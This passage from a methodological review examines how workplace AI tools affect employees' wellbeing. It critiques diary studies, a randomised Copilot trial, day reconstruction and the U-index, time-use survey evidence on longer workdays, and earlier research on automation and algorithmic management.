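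Among employees whose jobs required a lot of digital skill, one extra point of collaboration with AI went with 0.34 points more alienation. Among those whose jobs required little, the difference was 0.04 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Some of the printed numbers are inconsistent. The slopes for high and low digital demands should be equally far above and below the average slope of 0.14, but the high-demand slope of 0.34 is 0.20 above it and the low-demand slope of 0.04 is 0.10 below. Hai and colleagues' estimates for the whole route to corner-cutting imply a high-demand slope of about 0.21, which would fit much better.

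The correlation between alienation and corner-cutting is more puzzling. The paper prints it as −0.37, which would mean that people who feel more alienated cut fewer corners, the opposite of the +0.30 in the main analysis. Both could in principle be right, because a correlation across all entries also reflects differences between people, which pointed the other way for workers A and B in the previous section. But then the people who generally felt most alienated would have to be much less inclined to cut corners, with a correlation of roughly −0.6 between the two across people.

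That is hard to believe, because both alienation and corner-cutting rise with bad mood and with AI use in the same table. The minus sign is more likely an error, since +0.37 would fit the other results. But the paper's main claim about ethics depends on the link from alienation to corner-cutting, and readers cannot be sure of that link until somebody checks the figure against the data.

### Productive, but with less to be proud of

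Kobiella, Flores López and colleagues (2024), in *If the Machine Is As Good As Me*, asked whether ChatGPT changes how productive and accomplished people feel. The 21 participants were students aged 20 to 27 on a full-time course in Munich, and nearly all had worked full-time for more than six months. Their coursework was to write a consultancy-style industry report, so their days resembled those of junior consultants. They all used the free August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those people now use at work.

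Kobiella and colleagues shared a form in the group's chat at 6 p.m. every weekday for two weeks and left each one open for 24 hours. Participants rated their productivity and their sense of accomplishment on six-point scales and explained each rating in their own words. The researchers interviewed all the participants afterwards.

The participants submitted 182 daily entries and used ChatGPT on 86 of those days. They rated their productivity 5 or 6 on 65 per cent of the ChatGPT days, but rated their accomplishment that high on only 35 per cent.

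The written answers help explain the gap. Some participants felt they had not worked hard enough to deserve credit, and one said that using ChatGPT sometimes felt like cheating. Others thought the result belonged to ChatGPT more than to them. One participant asked, "If the machine is as good as me, then what use am I?" People felt more accomplished when the central ideas were their own and ChatGPT had only improved the presentation, and some took pride in finding the right prompt.

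In the forms, participants complained that having to check facts and fix generic text in ChatGPT's output made them less productive. In the interviews, however, they said the same work made them feel the result was theirs. An assistant whose drafts needed no correction might therefore make people feel more productive but reduce their sense of accomplishment. When interviewers asked how they would feel if ChatGPT produced a perfect result from their prompt, participants again talked about ownership, control and contribution.

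The ratings support fewer conclusions than the interviews do. Kobiella and colleagues report the two ratings only for days with ChatGPT, so readers can't tell whether the participants felt more accomplished on the 96 days without it. They may rarely choose a 5 or a 6 for accomplishment on any day. The summary also pools the 86 entries, so a participant who used ChatGPT every day counts for up to ten times as much as one who used it once.

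Diefenbach and colleagues had 32 students, 26 of them women, record how they used AI in their daily routines, and then considered what the students gained and lost by it. The researchers distinguish short-term from long-term goals. Evening diary entries tend to mix the two, because finishing a report early feels like a success that evening whether or not the writer learned anything from it.

### Telling people whether to use AI

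In all these diaries except part of the 2023 project, people used AI as their work required or as they preferred. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) assigned some AI use at random. In the summer of 2023, they invited 10,000 engineers at a large software company to join a trial of GitHub Copilot. At the time, Copilot mostly offered code suggestions as people typed and a chat window that answered questions. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

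The trial enrolled 228 engineers. Those who already used Copilot kept using it. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to a treatment group, which received Copilot for three weeks, or a control group, which agreed to use no generative AI for coding. They balanced the groups on gender and on how much people liked and trusted AI coding tools beforehand. All participants answered surveys at the start and end, and received a message every working day asking them to fill in a short diary.

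A quarter of the control group tried generative AI anyway, and a quarter of the treatment group never used it. Butler and colleagues excluded these people, along with anyone who had not completed a diary or the final survey. This left 106 engineers: 35 in the treatment group, 29 in the control group and 42 who had already been using Copilot.

Excluding the engineers who never opened Copilot undoes part of the randomisation. They were probably busier or more sceptical than those who did, so the remaining treatment group may be unusually receptive. The groups were also no longer balanced by gender, with women making up 29 per cent of the treatment group and 10 per cent of the control group. The usual remedy is to compare everyone by assigned group, whether or not they used Copilot.

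Agreement with the statement "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 over the three weeks, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Trust in the tools did not change, and neither did engineers' ratings of how they felt at work. If the quarter of the treatment group who never used Copilot had kept their old opinion of it, the average rise in liking among everyone offered it would have been about 0.67 instead of 0.89, which is still a clear improvement.

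The test behind these figures compares the start with the end, rather than the treatment group's change with the control group's, which is the comparison a randomised trial is designed to make. Another item in the same survey shows why this matters. Engineers in the treatment group became more convinced that they had a unique set of technical skills, with their average rising from 4.22 to 4.46, but the control group's average also rose, from 4.23 to 4.46. Butler and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage of AI that summer had made engineers surer of what it could not do. Ratings of liking and usefulness may well have risen because of Copilot, since people find out whether they like a tool by using it, but the published comparison can't separate Copilot's effect from that of the summer's news.

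The daily diary included ratings of energy and productivity from 1 to 5, and engineers returned 1,235 diaries, an average of 8.4 each. These ratings are the closest the trial comes to measuring experienced wellbeing, but Butler and colleagues report no analysis of them. They use the diaries only for the engineers' written comments and to calculate the share of days on which engineers used AI, which was 56 per cent among those allowed to use it.

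Comparing the two groups' energy ratings could have been valuable. The researchers assigned Copilot at random, so a difference in average daily energy could not have come from energetic people choosing to use it. Comparing days within the treatment group would have been less informative. Engineers often went without Copilot because they were in meetings or catching up on email, and one wrote that it was frustrating to get no coding done. Their energy might have been higher on Copilot days only because they could code on those days.

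At the start of the trial, engineers rated their energy at work 4.08 out of 5 and their sense of fulfilment 3.98. These ratings had little room to rise, which may be one reason why feelings about work did not change. The answers to open questions sound much more positive. When Butler and colleagues asked how AI tools had affected engineers' feelings about their work, 38 per cent of the 88 people who answered reported no change or none yet. The others most often mentioned more satisfaction, followed by less boredom, though some feared that firms would need fewer engineers. The wording of the question implied that there was an effect, which may have encouraged people to find one.

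According to the abstract, 84 per cent of participants reported positive changes in how they worked. But in the results, 84 per cent is the share of coded remarks that were positive, and 99 people made 129 such remarks.

The 2023 project also included an experiment with 126 consultants at an Indonesian property company. For three consecutive days, half had to avoid AI systems and the other half had to use them as much as possible. Prothom Alo reports that the results for the heavy users were similar to those for the Taiwanese engineers, and the South China Morning Post adds that the link with drinking after work did not appear. The experiment is better evidence that AI use itself contributes to loneliness and poor sleep than the engineers' surveys could provide. But it tested extremes, and few people are ever told to use AI as much as they can. Consultants who suddenly had to do without a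 familiar tool may also have felt different for reasons that have little to do with how ordinary work with AI feels.

### Where the diaries agree

Researchers found both benefits and costs wherever they asked about both. The table leaves out Yi and Kumar, who measured concern about AI rather than its use.

| Study | What went with more AI use, for the better | What went with more AI use, for the worse | Who decided how much AI people used |
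|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Knowledge gain | Information overload, poorer recovery | Workers, managers or the day's tasks |
| Ten-day US study | New ideas, reshaped tasks | Fear of replacement, cynicism | Workers, managers or the day's tasks |
| Hai and colleagues | Not the subject of the study | Alienation, corner-cutting | Workers, managers or the day's tasks |
| Kobiella and colleagues | Felt productivity, by participants' own account | Less sense of ownership, for some | Participants |
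| Butler and colleagues | Liking, perceived usefulness | No lasting measure got worse | Lot, with a quarter not adhering |
| Engineers in Taiwan, in Prothom Alo | Helping colleagues | Loneliness, insomnia, drinking | Workers, managers or the day's tasks |

Hai and colleagues set out to study harm, so the fact that they didn't report benefits is little evidence that there were none. In their 3 p.m. forms, collaboration with AI correlated with more negative mood (0.30) but also with slightly more positive mood (0.11), which may be a sign of a benefit.

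Poorer recovery after work, trouble detaching from it and insomnia also appear across three separate projects, in different countries and kinds of job. Output figures would not reveal these problems, and a question about job satisfaction probably would not either.

Across the diary studies, people also respond very differently to AI, depending on their openness to new experience, their attitude to AI, their resilience, and how much digital skill their job requires. An average effect of 0.14 could therefore describe almost nobody, if the effect is near zero for some people and twice the average for others.

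None of the studies reports a direct measure of felt autonomy, although several rely on it to explain their results. Hai and colleagues argue that AI alienates people because they lose control over their work, but they did not ask participants about control. Adding a question about it to the 3 p.m. form would have let them test the explanation. None of the diaries tested skill either. Shao and colleagues measured knowledge gain through a diary, which would not reveal mis-skilling.

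All the tools whose dates are clear are from 2023 or 2024, and they answered questions, drafted text or suggested code. A worker who supervises agents for most of the day may feel quite different from one who asks ChatGPT for an outline.

The participants are also a select group. Butler and colleagues invited 10,000 engineers and analysed data from 106. Hai and colleagues kept 229 of the 285 people they contacted, but they approached people they or their colleagues knew. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot at a large German research organisation that used recurring surveys about situations in which people used the tool. The researchers gave licences to 550 employees and expected about 20 per cent, or 110 people, to respond. They would have needed about 380 to represent the organisation's 32,000 staff. People who agree to answer questions about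 AI for two weeks may be unusually enthusiastic or unusually worried about it.

### Which came first, the feeling or the AI

Suppose Marta sleeps badly and arrives at work wishing she were somewhere else. She can't face the difficult files, so she lets the AI assistant decide more of them than usual. At 3 p.m. she reports that AI took part in most of her decisions, and at 5:30 she reports that she felt disconnected from her work. Someone who felt disconnected because they used AI could give the same answers.

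Hai and colleagues asked about AI use two and a half hours before they asked about alienation, but both times they asked about "today", so the gap doesn't show that the AI use came first. Marta's answer at 5:30 covers how she felt at nine in the morning, before she had opened the assistant.

Their figures allow a rough calculation of how strong this reverse effect would have to be. Suppose that AI has no effect on alienation at all, and that a worker who starts the day one point more alienated than usual works with AI *c* points more. The slope that a researcher would find between AI use and alienation is then

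slope = *c* × (within-person variance of alienation) ÷ (within-person variance of AI use)

The two variances are about 0.33 and 0.80, so *c* needs to be only 0.34 to produce the published slope of 0.14. If people's reliance on AI were a third of a point higher on days when they already felt one point more detached, that alone would produce the whole result, even if AI alienated nobody.

Alienation left over from the previous day is another possible explanation. Hai and colleagues controlled for the day of the week, mood, knowledge of AI and several personal characteristics, but not for the previous day's alienation. If a quarrel with a manager on Monday leaves Marta detached for two days, and she relies on AI more on Tuesday as a result, Tuesday's entry will show heavy AI use and high alienation. To explain the whole 0.14, both effects would have to be strong. If half of one day's alienation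 lasted until the next, each point of it would also have to raise the next day's AI use by about 0.7 points. So the previous day's alienation probably explains part of the 0.14 at most.

The researchers could easily have controlled for the previous day's feeling, since they already had the answers, but they would have lost Monday's entries, which had no previous day to compare with. In a five-day diary, this control also tends to underestimate how much of a feeling carries over, because each person's average is based on so few days. Ten or fifteen days would reduce both problems.

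Mood is a harder case because it is unclear whether researchers should control for it. If a bad mood makes people turn to AI and also makes them feel alienated, an analysis that leaves out mood attributes mood's effect to AI. But if using AI puts people in a bad mood, which then makes them feel alienated, controlling for mood removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Hai and colleagues measured mood once a day, on the same form as AI use, so their data cannot show which happened.

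Other researchers treat mood as a result of AI use. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* takes enthusiasm, comfort, anxiety and depression at work as its outcomes. Experiments also provide evidence that using AI affects how people feel about their next task. Braun's *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (2025) reports on research in *Scientific Reports* in which people who had completed a task with generative AI had much less desire to do a task without it. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes another experiment, in which people who had copied and pasted AI responses were 21 per cent less satisfied with the outcome when they went back to writing by hand.

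These after-effects make day-to-day comparisons harder to interpret. If using AI on Tuesday makes Wednesday's unaided work feel duller, Marta's mood will be lower on Wednesday, which the analysis counts as a day without AI. Comparing the two days will then make AI look better than it is.

Controlling for mood makes little difference in Hai and colleagues' data. In their model, each additional point of negative mood went with only 0.10 points more alienation. As a rough estimate from the published correlations, even if AI use caused all of the negative mood associated with it, including that mood in AI's effect would raise the slope from 0.14 to about 0.17. Hai and colleagues also found the same pattern when they repeated their analysis without any control variables. In other diary studies, where mood is the main outcome or strongly linked to it, controlling for mood could change the conclusion.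 Asking about mood before work begins would help, because AI use later in the day cannot have caused that mood.

Measuring mood early in the day would not account for workload, however, which Hai and colleagues say they did not control for. On a day when three colleagues are ill and the queue doubles, Marta may use the assistant more, feel more disconnected and cut more corners, all because she has too much to do. A researcher can also ask about workload, difficult customers and deadlines, but no questionnaire can cover everything that might affect both her AI use and her feelings. Randomly deciding each morning whether she uses the assistant would remove the need to measure all these factors, because the decision would not depend on how busy she is or how she slept.

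## Day reconstruction and time diaries

Day reconstruction avoids both the blended ratings of an evening diary and the interruptions of random prompts. In a single sitting, Marta rates each part of the previous day separately. If she used the AI assistant for only some parts, a researcher can compare her ratings with and without it.

### Rebuilding yesterday

Kahneman and colleagues set out the method in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), using the answers of 909 employed women. Cobb and Gross, who modelled their own questionnaire on the original, describe its four parts in *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*. People first answer general questions about their lives. They then write a diary of the previous day, thinking of it as a series of scenes in a film, and give each episode a short name such as "commuting to work"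 and a start and end time. Most episodes last between 15 minutes and two hours. After finishing the diary, people go back through it and report for each episode what they were doing, where and with whom, and how strongly they felt each of a dozen feelings, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). Finally, they answer questions about the day as a whole.

Participants write the diary before rating their feelings because people who start with the ratings tend to concentrate on the most memorable events, according to *As cold as a fish?*, a study of personality and mood. They keep the diary to themselves, so Marta can write "row with B about the backlog" to jog her memory, and the researcher sees only her answers about the episode.

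Ratings of particular episodes can differ greatly from general opinions. *Just how miserable is work?* (Biskup, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding from the 2004 paper that people call time with their children very enjoyable in general, but the episodes they reconstruct rank among the lowest for positive feelings. Workers might be equally wrong about AI, praising the assistant in a survey but rating most of yesterday's hours with it as tedious.

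The paper version takes 45 to 75 minutes to complete, which is a lot to ask of an employee. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* tested a shorter version in seven countries and notes that the original participants all lived in Texas.

To study work with AI, a researcher can ask whether each episode was AI-assisted, after asking about the feelings in it. The table shows a working day that Marta might reconstruct. It omits her lunch break and lists only the strongest good and bad feeling in each episode.

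| Time | Episode | AI-assisted | Strongest good feeling | Strongest bad feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:30 | Letters with the assistant | Yes | Enjoying myself, 4 | Worried, 1 |
| 10:30–11:00 | Correcting the assistant's letters | Yes | Enjoying myself, 2 | Frustrated, 4 |
| 11:00–12:10 | Phone calls with claimants | No | Friendly, 2 | Frustrated, 5 |
| 13:00–14:00 | Letters with the assistant | Yes | Enjoying myself, 3 | Impatient, 2 |
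| 14:00–15:50 | Phone calls with claimants | No | Friendly, 3 | Worried, 3 |
| 15:50–16:10 | Letters on her own | No | Happy, 2 | Frustrated, 3 |
| 16:10–17:50 | Letters on her own | No | Enjoying myself, 5 | Worried, 1 |

### The share of unpleasant time

Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009), in *National Time Accounting*, propose a simple way to summarise such a day. An episode counts as unpleasant if the strongest feeling in it is a negative one, that is, if the highest rating of any bad feeling is above the highest rating of any good one. The U-index (U for "unpleasant" or "undesirable") is the share of time that a person spends in unpleasant episodes:

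U*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* (I*ᵢⱼ* × h*ᵢⱼ*) ÷ Σ*ⱼ* h*ᵢⱼ*

Here h*ᵢⱼ* is the length of person *i*'s episode *j*, and I*ᵢⱼ* is 1 if the episode was unpleasant and 0 if it was not.

Three of Marta's episodes were unpleasant. She spent three hours on AI-assisted work, and half an hour of that was unpleasant, so her U-index for work with AI is 0.5 ÷ 3, or 17 per cent. One and a half of her other five hours were unpleasant, which is 30 per cent. Her U-index for the whole day is 2 ÷ 8, or 25 per cent.

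The main advantage of the U-index is that it doesn't require people to use the rating scale in the same way. Suppose Marta uses the whole range from 0 to 6 and Tomas never goes below 2 or above 4. Their average ratings are hard to compare, but each of them can still tell whether frustration or enjoyment was stronger in a given episode, and the index uses only that comparison from their ratings.

The U-index, however, does not measure how unpleasant an episode is. Krueger and colleagues compare it to the poverty rate, which measures how many people fall below a line but not how far. Marta's phone calls before lunch, when she rated frustration 5 and friendliness 2, count the same per minute as the mildly irritating letter at ten to four. If the assistant turned furious hours into annoying ones, her U-index would not change.

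A small change in one rating can also change the index a lot. In the long afternoon session of calls, Marta rated worry and friendliness equally, and a tie doesn't count as unpleasant. If she had rated worry one point higher, another 110 minutes would have counted as unpleasant and her U-index for the day would have risen from 25 to 48 per cent. One person's index for one day is therefore very unreliable, though these jumps average out over several hundred people.

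An older procedure compared the average of all the good feelings with the average of all the bad ones. Krueger and colleagues prefer to use the strongest feeling because bad feelings seldom occur together. Marta was frustrated when she corrected the letters but probably not sad or angry, so the average of her bad feelings would be low, and the older procedure might class that half-hour as pleasant. However, the usual list has eight bad feelings and four good ones, which gives a bad feeling more chances to be the strongest. U-indexes from studies that used different lists are therefore not directly comparable.

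For a group, the U-index is the plain average of its members' indexes. This is reasonable for whole days, which are about equally long for everyone, but awkward for time with AI. Suppose one worker used AI for ten minutes, all unpleasant, and another used it for six hours, one of which was unpleasant. Their U-indexes for AI use are 100 and 17 per cent, so the group average is 58 per cent. But only 70 of their 370 minutes with AI, or 19 per cent, were unpleasant. The 58 per cent describes the average user and the 19 per cent describes the average minute of use, so a researcher has to decide in advance which to study.

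Krueger and colleagues say in their *Rejoinder* to critics that they did not intend the U-index as a comprehensive measure of wellbeing. A worker who feels fine all day has a U-index of zero even if the software makes her decisions.

### The tool or the task

Of Marta's time with the assistant, 17 per cent was unpleasant, against 30 per cent of her time without it. But she used it only for letters, and most of her unpleasant time without it came from phone calls, so the comparison changes when the day is split by task.

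| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 30 of 180 minutes unpleasant (17%) | 20 of 120 minutes unpleasant (17%) |
| Phone calls | None | 70 of 180 minutes unpleasant (39%) |
| All work | 17% | 30% |

Writing letters was equally unpleasant with and without the assistant. The 13-point gap arises entirely because calls are more unpleasant than letters and the firm has not given her an AI system for calls. To learn how the tool changes the experience of work, a researcher has to compare the same task with and without it.

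The task label "letters" may be too broad if Marta gives the assistant only the routine ones. Asking her how difficult each letter was would help, but she judges the difficulty afterwards, and the assistant may affect her judgement. Drawing lots to decide whether she uses the assistant for each letter would avoid this problem.

Comparing the same task with and without AI can also mislead a researcher, because AI may change how people divide their time between tasks. Suppose Marta spent seven hours a day on letters and one on calls before she had the assistant. At the rates in the table, 19 per cent of that day would have been unpleasant. The assistant speeds up the letters, and her manager fills the time she saves with calls, so she now spends five hours on letters and three on calls. Now 25 per cent of her day is unpleasant, although neither task has become worse. A comparison within tasks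 would show no effect.

Both results are correct, but one measures the tool's effect on a task and the other its effect on a job. A worker deciding whether she is better off needs to know the effect on her job. To measure that, researchers have to compare whole days before and after the tool arrives, or the whole days of people who have it with those of people who do not.

All these sums also assume, as Krueger and colleagues state, that how an activity feels does not depend on how much time people spend on other activities. They suggest exercise as a possible exception, since it may raise someone's mood for the rest of the day. AI could be an exception in the other direction, given the experiments on its after-effects. If it makes Marta's later unaided letters feel duller, that effect appears in the table under "without AI".

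### How well reconstructed feelings match prompted ones

The 2004 paper reports that the women's answers corresponded closely to established results from experience sampling. Those results came from other people, so the comparison could not show whether an individual woman's reconstruction of a day matched her experience of it. Later researchers tested this by using both methods on the same people.

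Average levels of feeling match well across the methods. Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments, Daily Diaries*, followed 90 Americans aged 50 or over for a week. Participants answered six prompts a day, filled in a diary each evening and reconstructed one of the days. Those who were happier or sadder than others by one method were generally also happier or sadder by the other two. Results from the reconstructed day had correlations of at least 0.74 with those from the prompts and those from the diaries.

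Agreement was weaker for how much a person's feelings varied, at 0.38 to 0.54, partly because one reconstructed day can't show how much someone's mood varies over a week. The analysis covered only happiness and sadness, and neither is the feeling that an AI assistant would be most likely to change.

Lucas and colleagues, in *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method*, went further and compared the two methods' reports of the same moments. In two studies, they found that agreement depended heavily on the question:

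| What the researcher wants to know | Agreement between the methods |
|---|---|
| How much time people in general spend in a situation, and how they feel in it on average | High |
| Which people spend more time in a situation, or feel better in it, than others | Varied with the situation |
| When a given person was in a situation, and when that person felt better or worse | Quite low |

The bottom row concerns within-person effects. If 500 claims handlers reconstruct the previous day, the average rating of their AI-assisted episodes will probably be close to the average from prompts sent at random times that day. But Marta's ratings are a poor guide to whether she felt better at ten o'clock than at three.

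How well day reconstruction estimates within-person effects depends on the kind of recall error. If Marta and her 499 colleagues misremember their feelings in random directions, the errors make each person's difference between AI and other work less precise but largely cancel in the average. Misremembering when they used AI is a bigger problem because it puts some AI-assisted episodes in the wrong group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they were and shrinks the estimated effect.

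Shared expectations distort the results most, because they shift everyone's answers in the same direction and a larger sample doesn't correct that. Lucas and colleagues found preliminary evidence that how pleasant people expect a situation to be affects their day reconstructions more than their answers to experience-sampling prompts.

Biskup and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled 59 studies that had measured feelings at work and away from it. When people reported their feelings in real time, positive feelings were slightly stronger at work, by 0.09 standard deviations, which chance could explain. In day reconstruction studies, positive feelings were weaker at work, by 0.33. Negative feelings were stronger at work with both methods, by 0.16 standard deviations in real time and 0.36 in day reconstruction. For scale, Biskup and colleagues calculate that negative feelings differ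 by 0.19 between watching television and playing board games.

Biskup and colleagues suggest that people reconstructing a working day draw partly on their general idea of work, which tends to be gloomy, while people answering a prompt are thinking about the meeting or spreadsheet in front of them. This is plausible, but they knew of no study that had measured people's stereotypes of work. Only seven or eight of the studies used day reconstruction, and the difference between the methods became statistically reliable only after Biskup and colleagues left out one unusual study from each analysis.

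If the explanation is right, it applies even more strongly to AI. Workers have heard for years that AI will free them from drudgery or take their jobs, and this may affect how they remember using the assistant yesterday. A researcher can reduce the problem by asking people beforehand how they expect to feel when they use AI, much as Lucas and colleagues' second study asked how people expected particular situations to affect their mood. If enthusiasts and sceptics reconstruct their AI-assisted episodes very differently but answer experience-sampling prompts similarly, the reconstructions reflect their opinions of AI.

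People may also infer one answer from another. In *Mood States and Everyday Creativity*, corporate employees rated their mood and creativity with both methods, and the researchers matched 200 records from 11 of them. In both sets of records, employees rated themselves as more creative when they felt happy, active, concentrated or interested. They rated themselves as less creative when tired or sleepy only in the reconstructions. Perhaps the employees who remembered being tired concluded that they could not have been creative. A sample of 11 people is weak evidence for this, but a worker who remembers using AI might similarly conclude that she must have been productive.

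Biskup and colleagues found that people were less happy at work than elsewhere but more interested and alert, and also more frustrated and stressed. A U-index that uses only happiness and enjoyment as its good feelings therefore makes work look worse than one that also includes interest.

Any method that relies on episodes has difficulty capturing short events. Cobb and Gross randomly assigned volunteers to answer prompts, to make a note whenever an episode ended, or to reconstruct the day afterwards. The 17 volunteers whose data they analysed recorded 157 episodes, which lasted 94 minutes on average. A two-minute question to an AI assistant does not show up in an episode that long. Asking people how many minutes of each episode involved AI would recover some of these uses, though such estimates are rough. The length of episodes also differed between prompts and day reconstruction, which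 may mean that people who reconstruct a day are less accurate about time. Cobb and Gross found no sign that participants preferred day reconstruction to the other methods, even though it did not interrupt them.

### Time diaries and longer hours

National time-use surveys use a method similar to the first half of day reconstruction. In the American Time Use Survey, interviewers from the Bureau of Labor Statistics ask people what they did the day before and record it in a 24-hour diary divided into 15-minute intervals. About 11,200 people aged 15 or over take part each year, each of them once. The survey measures how long people work but includes no questions about AI, so researchers have to get that information elsewhere.

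Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, score each occupation's exposure to AI by using language models to measure how closely the description of its tasks resembles the text of AI-related patents. They then compare the diaries of 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023, leaving out the technology sector because they want to study people who use AI, not people who invent it. They estimate each person's weekly working hours by multiplying the hours worked on the diary day by seven.

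Jiang and colleagues' main result is that after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, working time rose in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. The difference was 3.75 hours a week, or about 32 minutes a day over a seven-day week, between an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking and one a quarter of the way up. Over the whole period from 2004, the same difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. About half of that remained when they compared each occupation only with itself at other times. Workers in exposed occupations also had less leisure, mainly less time for relaxing, socialising and travelling.

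Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations for the longer hours. AI may make each hour of work more valuable, so people work longer. AI may also help employers monitor effort. After the switch to home working in 2020, hours in jobs that could be done remotely rose more for workers who were more exposed to AI monitoring. Finally, workers may lack the bargaining power to take the gains as free time. The extra hours were greatest where a few employers dominated the local job market or where firms faced strong competition for customers.

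However, exposure scores don't measure use, so somebody who uses AI all day gets the same score as somebody in the same occupation who has never opened it. The diaries stop at the end of 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old, and many people in the occupations with extra hours could hardly have been using it for much of their work. Exposed occupations may also have differed in other ways in 2023, for example in how many people were returning to the office. Jiang and colleagues found larger increases in regions where more people searched for AI online, which supports their reading, but the diaries come from different people in different years, so they can't show how any one worker's day changed.

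An experiment with actual access to AI found the opposite. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, randomly gave some of 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. About 80 per cent of those with access used it. In the second half of the six-month trial, these users spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours.

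Both results may be right. An AI tool can save each worker time when employers leave targets alone, but once every firm in an industry has AI, employers may expect more and everyone's workday may lengthen. The experiment is far better evidence of how using AI affects a worker's hours, though, because it assigned access at random.

Time diaries also record too little about the working day. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, find that workers take the time they save with AI mainly as leisure on the job. If Marta finishes her letters at three and reads the news until five, a time diary will probably record those two hours as work, though she may have enjoyed them.

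### A smaller share of a longer day

If AI does lengthen the working day, the U-index can fall even as people spend more hours in an unpleasant state. Suppose 25 per cent of Marta's eight-hour day is unpleasant, or 2 hours. A year later she works ten hours a day, and 22 per cent of that time is unpleasant. Her U-index has fallen by three percentage points, but her unpleasant time has risen to 2.2 hours a day.

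An increase of two hours a day is larger than any in Jiang and colleagues' data. Their increase of 3.75 hours a week would add 45 minutes to each of five working days. Marta's U-index at work would then have to fall from 25 to just under 23 per cent to keep her unpleasant time at two hours.

Whether the ten-hour day is worse overall also depends on what the extra hours replaced. If Marta is awake for 16 hours and 5 per cent of her free time is unpleasant, an eight-hour working day gives her 2.0 unpleasant hours at work and 0.4 outside it, 2.4 in total. A ten-hour working day gives her 2.2 and 0.3, or 2.5 in total. If 10 per cent of her free time were unpleasant, both totals would be 2.8 hours. Researchers who measure only working time can't make this comparison, which requires recording the length of the working day and, ideally, having people reconstruct the evening too.

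### Existing surveys and the missing question about AI

Krueger and colleagues wanted national statisticians to record how people feel as well as how they spend their time, and designed a telephone survey modelled on the American Time Use Survey to show that this was practical. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later added a wellbeing module to the American Time Use Survey in 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2021. Interviewers ask about three activities chosen at random from each person's diary. For each one, the person rates from 0 to 6 how happy, sad, stressed, tired and in pain they felt, and how meaningful the activity was.

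The module could show whether people in occupations exposed to AI feel worse at work than others, but not how AI-assisted work feels, because the diary records most job tasks as "work", whether people are drafting letters or calming an angry customer. The 2021 round also predates ChatGPT. And because the module covers only three activities per person, it rarely includes two stretches of work by the same person to compare.

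Grube and colleagues adapted day reconstruction to jobs in 2008, under the name event reconstruction method. The researcher asks people to recall the events of a recent working day one at a time and rate their feelings during each, then uses the average as a measure of job satisfaction in place of an overall rating. Marta's 7 out of 10 in the staff survey reflected her commute and the rumour of restructuring, and event reconstruction would leave most of that out. It would also take less time than a full day reconstruction, since she could skip breakfast and the evening. But if the researcher doesn't weight events by their length, a five-minute argument will count as much as two calm hours.

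No published day reconstruction study seems to have recorded AI use yet. The nearest is *Imagining Future Digital Assistants at Work* (2022), which combined prompts with day reconstruction to collect the daily tasks of people in different occupations. It aimed to find out what help future assistants should give, and workers imagined one that would manage their time, tasks and information. Repeating it now would need only two more questions about each episode, asking how the person felt and whether an assistant was involved.

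## Earlier studies of automation and algorithmic management

Machines and software paced, assigned and scored people's work long before AI assistants. Researchers disagreed about whether automation made jobs better or worse, partly because they disagreed about whether to ask workers about their jobs.

### Asking the worker or examining the job

The sociologist Robert Blauner argued in *Alienation and Freedom* (1964) that automation could improve work. He compared four American industries: printing, where craft skills survived; textiles, where workers minded machines; car manufacture, where they worked on an assembly line; and chemicals, where they monitored a largely automatic process. He found the most alienation in the car plants. Chemical operators could move about, vary their pace and feel responsible for the process, so Blauner expected alienation to fall as automation replaced the assembly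 line. Much of his evidence came from a 1947 survey that asked factory workers about their jobs.

Harry Braverman reached the opposite conclusion in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers use machinery to take planning and judgement away from workers, leaving them simpler tasks that cost less. He relied on management writings, occupational statistics and engineers' studies of automated plants. In one of these studies, James Bright suggested that the skill operators need tends to rise in the early stages of automation and then fall. Braverman deliberately left workers' views of their jobs out of the book.

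Blauner and Braverman could both have been right about the same plant. An operator who walks between gauges may feel freer than a car worker but need less skill than the craftsman who once did the job. Blauner's survey answers could not show how much skill the work required, while Braverman used documents, which left out how it felt.

Blauner compared workers in different industries, and chemical firms may have paid better or attracted people who liked that kind of work. Braverman relied heavily on accounts of how managers and engineers designed jobs, although workers often keep more discretion than the design allows. Neither followed the same people before and after a machine arrived.

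### What the software takes over

Algorithmic management can take over much of a food delivery rider's job. According to *Measuring workload of Food Delivery Riders Under Algorithmic Management*, riders compete for orders they know little about, and the platform rates them using numerical targets and game-like incentives.

| Decision | Under algorithmic management | With an AI tool the worker has chosen |
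|---|---|---|
| Work instructions | An app allocates a courier's orders and plans the route | The worker picks the task, though a ready-made draft still shapes how she does it |
| Scheduling | A program sets the shifts, sometimes at short notice | Hours usually stay as they were |
| Monitoring | A warehouse system times each task and each break | The tool may log its use, and the employer may look |
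| Evaluation | Scores and customer ratings affect pay, shifts or dismissal | Managers may raise targets because the tool is there |

Martín, Jelenko and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation*, reviewed research on how such software affects workers' health, selecting 39 publications from 2022 to 2024 out of more than 600 references. They conclude that algorithmic management adds to workload and time pressure while reducing workers' control and their contact with other people. However, *Looking at both sides of algorithmic control and employee well-being* (2026) cites work suggesting that it can improve wellbeing, because workers find an algorithm's decisions fairer.

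### Shifts that change at short notice
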